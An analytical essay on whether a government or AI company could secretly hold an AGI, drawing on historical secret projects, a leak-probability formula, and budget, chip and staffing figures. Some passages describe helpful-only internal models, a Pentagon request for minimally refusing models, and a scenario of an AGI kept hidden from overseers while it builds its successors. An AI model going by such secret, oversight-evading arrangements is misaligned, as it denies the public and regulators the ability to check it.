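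Besides its legal powers over companies, the Chinese government can restrict foreign travel by the people who build AI. Press reports in 2025 said that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and that some employees of the developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

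China has less to lose from a takeover than the United States does, because it can stop researchers from leaving the country. It also has less to gain, because a company whose founders need permission to travel is unlikely to refuse the government much. Foreign observers learned of these travel restrictions mainly from unnamed sources, and they would probably find a Chinese takeover just as hard to detect.

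India is still trying to establish a capable national AI developer. In 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model with subsidised computing power, and it has since considered taking a stake in the company. Sarvam's models do not compete with the most capable American ones, so a stake would be industrial policy, not a sign that India had found an AGI.

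### How fast, and on what evidence?

The Fable affair supports the doubter on speed. The models went offline worldwide little more than a day after Jassy's call and about nine hours after the government's first demand. The government did this with an old law and doubtful authority. If officials recognised an AGI and wanted to stop its release, they would not need months to act. Any long delay would have to come from officials failing to notice or understand what the company had.

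The same affair supports the doubter least on whether officials would notice a secret project. By Anthropic's account, officials knew about Fable 5 before its release and raised no objection. They acted after Amazon's researchers tested the public version and Amazon's chief executive happened to be on the phone to the White House. The researchers could not have tested a model that Anthropic kept to itself, so officials would have had to learn about it some other way.

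The evidence that persuaded them was also thin, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, because much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration. A government that will shut down a model on such evidence might also take over a company that has no AGI. The earlier calculation included a 20% chance of a takeover out of fear to account for this. One disputed shutdown isn't enough to tell whether 20% is the right figure, but it is a good reason to think the chance is above zero.

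The chance that a government would choose a takeover mattered most in that calculation, and American officials have consistently stopped short of one. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government stopped buying from it. When officials thought that Mythos was more dangerous than any other model, they restricted who could use it, then settled for promises and early access. They left the weights, the staff and the shares with Anthropic. The only large stake they took was in a chip maker, and it did not give them control. This record supports putting the chance of choosing a takeover at 0.3 or lower, though no official is known to have believed that any of these systems was AGI. Officials might choose differently if they thought a model could decide a war.

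The public found out about the June order because it cut off hundreds of millions of users. The Commerce Department had used a kind of letter that lets it confidentially impose a licence requirement on a single company. If the letter had covered a model that Anthropic had never released, no customer would have lost access. The government could have controlled who used the model from that evening on, and outsiders might have seen no change.

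## How long have large technical projects been kept secret?

A secret order about an unreleased model would stay secret only while everyone who knew kept quiet. Six past projects give some idea of how long the secrecy might last.

Besides the Manhattan Project, the six include Colossus, an electronic computer that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used against a German high command cipher. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. IBM designed a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist a code-breaking method that academics hadn't yet discovered. Corona was the first series of American satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, and the F-117 was the first combat aircraft designed mainly to avoid radar.

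| Project | People who knew | Secret from the public | What rivals or outside experts knew | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 employed at the peak, most of them ignorant of the purpose | 1942–1945 (3 years) | Soviet intelligence knew from the start | The government announced the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Colossus | A few hundred who built or worked with it | 1943–1975 (32 years) | A spy gave the Soviet Union messages in the same cipher | The British government released photographs |
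| Public-key cryptography | Three inventors and some colleagues | 1970–1997 (27 years) | American academics reinvented it in 1976–77 | GCHQ published its papers |
| Attack on DES-type ciphers | About ten designers and some officials | 1974–1992 (18 years) | Academics had rediscovered it by 1990 | A designer spoke after the rediscovery |
| Corona | Probably thousands | 1958–1995 (37 years) | Soviet diplomats were objecting to spy satellites by 1962 | President Clinton declassified it |
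| F-117 | Probably thousands | 1978–1988 (10 years) | From 1980, that the US was developing such aircraft | The Pentagon announced it |

No whistleblower revealed any of the six projects to the public. The governments mostly chose when to reveal them, usually after secrecy had lost much of its value.

### Half a million workers

People usually cite the Manhattan Project to show that a huge project can stay secret. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found from personnel records that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak. Turnover was so high that he estimates about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or roughly one in every 250 Americans.

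Most of the half a million people who worked on the atomic bomb built or operated the plants. The Army told them only what their jobs required, so most never knew the secret and couldn't have revealed it. The design laboratory at Los Alamos had a couple of thousand staff at most.

The Manhattan Project leaked despite efforts to keep it secret. The Army's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The Atomic Heritage Foundation recounts that in June 1943 Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing". In March 1944, Cleveland Press reporter John Raper published a story about the project. Wellerstein described the story in an interview on WQXR. Raper had learned of Los Alamos and that J. Robert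 Oppenheimer was its director, but could only guess what Oppenheimer was making.

Price later called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this claim with Wellerstein's finding that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. The public stayed ignorant because the leaks were scattered and censors discouraged editors from following them up. Readers in Cleveland also couldn't tell a true story about a mysterious town from a wild rumour. Readers could have the same trouble with a real leak about AGI, since people online already claim every week that some laboratory has it.

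### What the Soviet Union knew

Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American bomb efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg). The American public found out about four years later. Security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), they caught no spies there. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, the best-known spy at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950.

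The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out from scientific journals, without any spying, that the West was working on an atomic bomb. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. American physicists would normally have discussed such an important result, but none responded. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from them. He concluded that the West had classified the research, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme (Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*).

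Flerov was right. The editors of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, were withholding papers relevant to the bomb for fear that German scientists would use them, and they didn't publish them until 1946, according to APS News (2024). His inference was also a good one. Fission had been among the most exciting subjects in physics since its discovery in 1938, so a sudden silence was much more likely if governments had classified the work than if physicists had lost interest. There was a third possibility, which is that the war had simply moved the physicists to other jobs. Many of them had in fact gone to work on radar. But that would have thinned out the papers on every subject, and it doesn't explain why one subject vanished. (Silence means less in AI, where companies routinely withhold their methods.)

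It is harder to say how much difference Flerov made. Soviet officials already had reports from their spies, and they recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed the Western work. But Igor Golovin, who worked under the head of the Soviet bomb programme, later said that "the complete lack of any American response" to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

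Germany had physicists as good as the Americans, but it never learned how far the American bomb project had got. When the British told a group of interned German scientists about Hiroshima, hidden microphones recorded several of them refusing to believe it. They had decided that nobody could build a bomb during the war, so they had little reason to look for signs of one. An outsider who is sure that AGI is decades away could miss the signs of a secret project for the same reason.

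### Secret ideas

In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ suggested that a person could publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a second. This secret work needed no factory, because the methods were mathematics that fitted on a few sheets of paper. As far as is publicly known, only a small circle of officials in Britain and the United States knew about them.

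American academics soon caught up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published the equivalent of Cocks's method, now called RSA, the next year. GCHQ still said nothing. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him only that "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. GCHQ put the first of six internal papers online in December 1997 (Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* now credits both the British and American groups with the discovery.

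GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography stayed secret for 27 years, but the method itself became public after only about six. The second figure is more useful for estimating how long a hidden lead would last. GCHQ also got little out of its lead. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British didn't see that their invention could solve the problem of distributing keys, and never thought of digital signatures. A small group that can't discuss its discovery with outsiders may not see its uses.

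IBM's secret lasted longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked the company for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. By 1974 the designers knew of an attack that academics later named differential cryptanalysis. A cipher like DES combines the message with a secret key through an operation called exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. An attacker who doesn't know the key *k* can have two messages *a* and *b* encrypted and compare them:

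(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out of the difference between two messages, so the attacker can predict how that difference is likely to pass through the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. When the outputs match a prediction, he can deduce parts of the key. IBM chose the cipher's lookup tables so that this would take more than 100 trillion messages, all encrypted by the machine under attack.

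The government published DES in full in 1977, but not the reasons for its design. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the designers, says that the decision to withhold them followed discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. The attack worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage by publishing it. Coppersmith's account does not settle whether the NSA knew of the attack before IBM did. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, says that the NSA also altered the algorithm and cut the key length by more than half, and many people suspected it of planting a hidden weakness.

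The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack in the late 1980s. At first it was faster than trying every key only on versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, and the real cipher had 16. They also found that almost any change to the tables made DES weaker. The tables had therefore been public evidence since 1977 that the designers knew about the attack, but nobody could interpret that evidence without knowing the attack too. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the IBM team had kept quiet for 18 years.

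### Secrets with buildings and runways

The British government could hide Colossus, a room-sized computer, nearly as easily as an idea, because only ten existed by the end of the war and Bletchley Park was already secret. After the war the British dismantled most of them, and their designer, Tommy Flowers, burned his records on orders. For the next 30 years people believed that the US Army's ENIAC had been the first large electronic computer. But the Soviet Union knew that the British could read the cipher that Colossus later attacked, because John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked at Bletchley until 1943, had passed on decoded messages.

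Rockets are harder to hide. The US government launched more than a hundred Corona satellites and at first described them as scientific missions under the name Discoverer. Each satellite dropped its film to Earth in a capsule, and in 1964 one came down in Venezuela, where farmers found it. The Soviet Union could track the satellites and quickly understood what they were for. In 1962 it proposed that the United Nations ban spying from space. Corona was officially secret for 37 years. For most of that time, the secrecy protected the quality of the cameras and the choice of targets and spared both governments some embarrassment, but it didn't hide the satellites' existence.

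The F-117 followed a similar pattern. The Air Force flew it only at night from a remote base in Nevada. But the defence secretary had announced in 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that were very hard to detect, and when an F-117 crashed in California in 1986, reporters guessed what it was. By then a toy company was selling a model of the aircraft, with the wrong shape and name. Lockheed's engineers had also relied on theory from a paper that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in 1962.

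Outsiders generally soon learned that the big physical projects existed, though the details stayed secret for longer. Ideas could stay entirely secret until somebody else had them. A hidden AGI would share features of both. Training it would take an enormous data centre, but the leading companies already run such data centres openly, so they wouldn't need to hide one the way the Army tried to hide Oak Ridge. They would have to hide only what one of their training runs had produced, which makes their secret more like IBM's than the Manhattan Project's. A company without a known data centre, or a government starting from nothing, would have to hide the data centre as well.

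How long the lead lasted would still depend on rivals. Several companies are working on the same problem with similar methods and people, which is roughly the position the academic cryptographers were in. If that comparison holds, a competitor would probably match a hidden AGI long before anyone admitted having it. At the current pace of AI, the lead would probably be much shorter than GCHQ's six years.

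### A formula for leaks

The cancer researcher and science writer David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that certain conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need far too many people to keep quiet. His model for a group of constant size is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

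- *L* is the chance that an insider has exposed the secret by time *t*.
- *t* is the time in years since the secret began.
- *N* is the number of people who know it.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.
- *φ* is the expected number of exposures per year from the whole group.
- *e* is the constant 2.718.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out.

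| Exposed secret | Assumed insiders | Years | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest *p*, which is the most favourable to secrecy, the chance that one insider stays quiet for a year is 0.99999591. The chance that all 5,000 people in a group stay quiet is that figure raised to the power of 5,000, or 0.9798, so φ is about 0.0202. Over ten years φt is 0.202, and *L* is 1 − e^(−0.202), or about 18%. With the FBI's *p*, φ is 0.706 and *L* over the same ten years is 99.9%. The model's result therefore ranges from a fairly safe secret to near-certain exposure, depending on which scandal is used to estimate *p*.

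Few people who suspect a hidden AGI think it has existed for ten years, so a shorter period is more relevant. If 5,000 people knew of an AGI, the chance of exposure within one year would be 2% with the lowest *p* and 51% with the highest. A year without a leak would therefore lower the odds that it existed by a factor of between 1.02 and about 2. With 500 insiders, the factor would be at most about 1.1.

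The original paper contained a mistake, which a reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out three days after publication. Grimes had also applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die, but he used the number left at the end as if it had been that small all along. Some of his curves then showed the chance that the secret had come out falling over time, which is impossible. In Grimes's *Correction* (2016), the formula adds up the risk from each moment:

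L(t) = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds), where φ(s) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(s)

*N(s)* is the number of insiders at time *s*, and the integral from 0 to *t* is the running total of φ. If the number of insiders falls at a steady rate from 5,000 to 2,500 over ten years, the original formula gives a 10% chance of exposure and the corrected one about 14%. If the number stays at 5,000, the two formulas give the same result.

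### How far to trust it

The number of insiders in each scandal is close to a guess. Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff as insiders to PRISM, although he accepted that far fewer knew about it. The journalist Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the true number may have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, *p* is a hundred times higher, and a group of 5,000 would almost certainly fail to keep its secret for ten years. Robbins also objects that three cases are far too few, that all of them are American, and that none involves a group of ten or twenty people.

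The model treats leaks as independent, as Grimes says in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In the model, one person's silence is no evidence about anyone else's, and a group that has kept a secret for 20 years is as likely to fail next year as one that began yesterday. Real insiders share an employer, a set of laws and often a belief in what they are doing. Suppose these shared influences keep everyone silent for good in half of all projects, while people in the other half leak at twice Grimes's lowest rate. The average rate is unchanged, but the chance that a group of 5,000 is exposed within 50 years drops from 64% to 43%. Some secrets will then last far longer than the model predicts, as Colossus did for everyone at Bletchley who believed that silence was a lifelong duty.

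Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but the Manhattan Project stayed secret despite hundreds. The formula also breaks down for very large groups, because φ can't rise above 1. Even if a billion people knew a secret, the formula would give only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.

The rough point that more insiders and more time make exposure more likely still holds, but few people doubted it. We can't use the formula to determine whether a particular laboratory could hide an AGI for a year. It is more useful for checking the claim that somebody would surely have talked. People who make that claim are assuming either a high *p* or a great many insiders, and they ought to say which.

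### The secrets still missing from the list

This record includes only secrets that eventually came out, because nobody can count the ones that haven't. A list compiled in 1996 would have left out GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography, which was still secret. The secrets that last longest are the most likely to be missing, so the record understates how long secrets last. Grimes's *p* is probably too high for the same reason. He concedes that this is possible, but thinks his high estimates of the number of insiders more than offset it.

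Two episodes in cryptography hint at what the public record might be missing. After GCHQ's announcement, Schneier wrote that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known about, he refused to answer.

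Fame biases the list in the opposite direction. People remember Bletchley Park because its secret lasted, and they forget the many projects that leaked within weeks. So six famous cases can't show how often projects stay secret. The list probably leaves out few factories that stayed secret, since a large plant leaves behind buildings, bills and thousands of former workers. But an idea that ten people had in 1974 may leave only some papers in a safe, and if no outsider has rediscovered it, no one has a reason to ask about it.

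## Could a classified government programme be ahead of the companies?

American agencies have been ahead of unclassified work in hardware as well as in cryptography. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, no longer needed two of its space telescopes and gave them to NASA. Their mirrors were as wide as that of Hubble, then NASA's largest telescope in orbit.

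Secrecy about budgets and research also makes it hard to rule out a classified AI programme. The Pentagon publishes a single total for its military intelligence programme and keeps the rest classified, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. Researchers with security clearances mostly can't publish their work, so a lack of papers from the National Security Agency (NSA) is very weak evidence that it has no research to report.

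A government programme might therefore stay hidden. To be ahead of the companies, it would also need money, chips and people, or a way to do without them.

### Money

Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, $78.1 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Military intelligence got another $30.9 billion. The total of $109 billion had to pay for satellites, spies and analysts as well as any AI.

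After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Some later raised their plans, and the company figures in the table are the later ones, from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

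| Who | 2026 budget or planned capital spending |
|---|---|
| US national and military intelligence together | $109 billion |
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion |
| Meta | about $150 billion |
| The four companies together | about $745 billion |

The companies' annual rate of spending is nearly seven times the American intelligence budget. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, according to a Financial Times count in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

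The gap in money for frontier AI is probably smaller than this. Much of the companies' spending goes on computers that serve customers, and some of Amazon's goes on warehouses. The government also has secret money outside the two intelligence programmes, which leave out some drones, for example (UA.News' *Pentagon announces $30.9bn US military intelligence budget*). The whole defence request for 2026 was $1.01 trillion (HSToday's *Senior Officials Outline President’s Proposed FY26 Defense Budget*), and officials could probably hide an AI programme costing $10 billion a year in that. Hiding $100 billion would be much harder, because it is a tenth of the request.

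The Pentagon has asked for $50 billion for military intelligence in 2027, 62% more than it received for 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives no reason for the increase except the secretary's strategic priorities. The increase could include money for a secret AI programme, but even all $19 billion of it would be less than 3% of what the four companies are spending.

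### Chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Only Samsung and Intel have plants that come close to TSMC's, and all three rely on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns.

The NSA used to have its own chip plant, opened in 1990 at its Maryland headquarters and run by a contractor, National Semiconductor. According to Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, the plant cost more than $200 million and was originally meant to supply the NSA itself. Later the agency looked for outside customers and offered them small batches made quickly.

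The plant did not keep the government at the leading edge. The government came to rely on IBM for advanced chips that it could trust, but IBM sold its plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Design & Reuse's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* reports that the sale left the government with one trusted plant, which could make nothing finer than the 32-nanometre generation. Intel had been selling chips of that generation since 2010. The Pentagon also makes some chips itself, but a Department of Defense budget document for 2018 describes these mainly as parts that commercial manufacturers have stopped making or won't bid for.

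A secret AI programme would have to buy its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else, possibly through a contractor. The chips would be no better than OpenAI's, and the programme would probably have fewer of them. El Capitan, the most powerful computer that the American nuclear weapons laboratories have announced, has about 44,000 processors that can run AI. A single xAI data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 in 2025.

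### People

About 65% of new AI PhDs from North American universities joined companies in 2021, 28% stayed in universities and fewer than 1% went into government, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023. These figures are old and miss people who work for an agency through a contractor. The few who joined government could also include some brilliant people, since the NSA has long hired mathematicians in large numbers. But ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while the companies pay their best researchers millions.

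An agency also has fewer people to choose from. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied the researchers who wrote the best papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates will have become American citizens, but many others couldn't get a security clearance.

In 1970 the NSA and GCHQ probably employed most of the West's cryptographers, and academics had barely started on the subject. In AI, companies employ most of the experts, which is the main reason to be careful with the precedents from cryptography.

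### What the agencies use

The Pentagon buys its AI from the companies. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts like Anthropic's in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about these deals, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat, and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put their AI on its most restricted networks (Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*).

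Pentagon officials don't talk as if they had anything better than the companies' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", meaning Anthropic's Claude. He worried about what would have happened if Anthropic had fallen behind. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's unclassified AI portal, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the complaint is evidence of slow bureaucracy more than of weak models.

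The Energy Department's Genesis Mission looks more like a national AI project, but its platform gives researchers access to existing frontier models. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 with an executive order comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The shared computing platform connects the department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies. At a demonstration in July 2026, a video told researchers to pick a model, generate a key and start work, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

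The Energy Department set aside $293 million for the Genesis Mission's first large group of research teams, who work on problems such as fusion energy and chip design. In October, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered the mission's consortium about eight times as much, $2.4 billion, in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The mission's director, Darío Gil, has complained that people focus too much on the AI. "It's AI for something," he said, meaning science and engineering (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

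*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the mission includes classified AI development by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. Its laboratories would suit a hidden programme because they already have guarded buildings, scientists with security clearances and very fast computers. That is a reason to look there first, but "classified AI development" could easily mean using a commercial model to help maintain warheads.

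### Would a government with a better model buy a worse one?

The Pentagon used threats to try to get Claude on its own terms. When the threats failed, it spent more than six months moving its classified work to other companies' models. This would be odd if it had a stronger model of its own, so it probably doesn't have one.

But the people who buy AI for the Pentagon may not know everything the NSA has, just as Truman didn't know about the atomic bomb when he was vice president. An agency might also keep its best model from ordinary users because wide use would expose the model, or because the agency lacked the computers to serve so many people. In the 1980s the Air Force bought hundreds of ordinary F-16s while secretly flying the F-117, so anyone who inferred from those purchases that it had no stealth aircraft would have been wrong.

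If a government with a better secret model had a 60% chance of still depending on commercial ones, for reasons like these, and a government without one was certain to depend on them, the likelihood ratio in favour of "no better model" would be 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7. Someone who had put the chance of a secret model at 10% would then lower it to about 6%. The purchases are evidence against a secret model, but the shortage of money, chips and people is a better reason to doubt that one exists.

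The NSA's push for export controls on Anthropic's models is even harder to interpret, because the agency would want to keep Mythos away from China whether or not it had something better.

### How a government could still be ahead

Most of the case against a secret programme assumes that it would need about as much computing as the companies do. A much better training method would change that. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. An agency with one-fiftieth of a company's computing would need a method 50 times as efficient:

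log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 halvings, and 5.6 × 8 months ≈ 45 months

A classified programme would therefore need methods nearly four years ahead of the companies'. That is conceivable, since IBM's cipher designers were more than ten years ahead of the academics. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that today's methods could also be improved a great deal.

But a mathematician at GCHQ could check a new cipher on paper. AI researchers usually have to test a training method with experiments, including large ones, because what helps a small model may not help a big one. An agency with a fiftieth of the computing power can run far fewer experiments. It would also have to rediscover the companies' secret methods before it could get ahead of them. A breakthrough that needed mostly thought and little testing is still possible, and budgets and chip supplies would not be evidence against it.

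Modifying a company's model would be much easier than building a better one from scratch. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data, as The Decoder reported. Training would take place in approved data centres, and company staff would need clearances to see the data. Until then, the models could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. A model trained on surveillance reports would contain information that no public model has, but it wouldn't necessarily reason any better.

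An agency might also want a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a Pentagon contract document that called for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Removing refusals would let officials use abilities that the public version withholds, but the company would still have built those abilities.

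A better harness, the software around the model, might add more. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness and no retraining, so an agency with a good harness and plenty of computing power could get better results from a commercial model than ordinary customers do. With an open model, it wouldn't even need the supplier's help. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* says that anyone can inspect and modify Nvidia's Nemotron models, which the Pentagon has arranged to use. Classified improvements like these very likely exist, and they may be ahead of anything on sale at particular tasks. But they would fall far short of a secret AGI unless the underlying model was already close to one.

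A joint project inside a company is the most plausible way for a government to have a secret AGI, because it would use the company's own chips, money and staff. Officials could put the company's best unreleased model to work on classified problems and ask the company not to mention it. The government would then be ahead of the public and rival companies, but not of its partner, and keeping the secret would depend on the company's staff as much as on the government's. Parts of this arrangement already exist, since Anthropic has promised officials early access to its most capable models and the companies' engineers work closely with the Pentagon. The public saw the 2025 contracts only because of a lawsuit, and many pages were heavily redacted.

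### China

The Chinese government can order companies to cooperate and keep quiet, so a joint project would be easier to arrange there. It has also kept advanced computers out of public view. In 2021 Western experts concluded that China had two supercomputers that could do more than a billion billion calculations a second, before any American machine had officially reached that speed. China entered neither in the public world ranking. Outsiders learned about one partly from scientific papers by its users.

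Chips are a bigger obstacle for China than for the United States. American rules bar the direct sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, although LaC News24 notes that they can still use them remotely. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was his company's problem and that money never had been. A secret state project would have the same problem, and any chips it took would be unavailable to DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors. Money might be short as well. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about $246 billion, a third of what the four American companies are spending in 2026, though many foreign analysts think the real figure is higher.

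The Chinese military also relies on models that others built. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the army had made a military chatbot from Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. In 2025 Reuters found army procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Like the Pentagon's purchases, these notices show what ordinary units use, but not what a secret laboratory uses, since it wouldn't advertise for a supplier.

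## Could a company hide an AGI from its government and the public?

A company could hide an AGI by using it internally and not releasing it, without needing a secret budget or a guarded site. Using a model inside the company before releasing it, or instead of releasing it, is called internal deployment. Frontier developers do this with nearly every new model, so some secrecy isn't a sign that a company has anything unusual.

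A company's staff often have a stronger version of a model than customers get later. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models launch training runs or write to experimental code, which no customer's chatbot can do. So even a complete list of a company's products would understate what its employees can do with AI.

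### Reasons to keep the best model inside

When companies withhold a model, the reason they give in public is that it is dangerous. Anthropic says in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it withheld the model from the public largely because of its hacking ability. The newsletter writer Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have exploited the flaws the model found. Nothing suggests that it did, but a less scrupulous company would have had the same opportunity and a good reason to keep the model secret.

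The most valuable use of a very capable model may be the developer's own research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access could be small by comparison. Selling access would also let competitors use the model in their own research, and serving customers would take up chips that the company could use to train its next model.

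Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has said that it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, which it describes as its only product. It will presumably keep any AGI it builds before then inside the company, so its lack of a product is no evidence about how far it has got.

These incentives depend on how capable the model is. A model that makes researchers slightly faster is probably worth more to the company if sold, because the revenue funds the next data centre. The company has a strong reason to keep a model internal only when the model can do much of the research itself, which an AGI could do by definition.

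### A secret shared with the president

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives more weight to fear of intervention. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first AGI will by default stay secret for some months. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and security staff would know about it, and so few people would be enough because the AGI would do much of the work. The leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down, so they would stay quiet while the system helped to build its successors. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

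Kokotajlo nevertheless expects the company to tell the White House. If an employee raised the alarm about a project the president knew nothing about, the president might shut it down. If the company had already told him that the technology was dangerous and had to be kept from China, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks that even completely selfish executives would see this and tell the president.

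If he is right, the company and the president would be keeping the secret together, and the lack of a visible takeover would mean very little. But the company would have to trust the president. Anthropic reportedly gave officials advance notice of Fable 5 and still lost the model for 18 days. Executives who remember that might tell officials less next time. That would be risky, because a president who learned of an AGI from a whistleblower would have more reason to seize it than one who had known all along.

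The small circle is the more convincing part of the argument, and Grimes's leak formula gives a rough idea of how much it would help. At his highest leak rate, a secret shared by 5,000 people has a 41% chance of coming out within nine months, compared with 3.5% for one shared by 200. The leak rate and the figure of 200 are both close to guesses, but a company that could confine an AGI to a few teams would be much less likely to have the secret leak.

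Anthropic didn't do that with Mythos Preview. It held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, then let its staff use an early version widely. Kokotajlo would reply that companies will confine their models more tightly as the stakes rise. He also says he would be wrong about secrecy altogether if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

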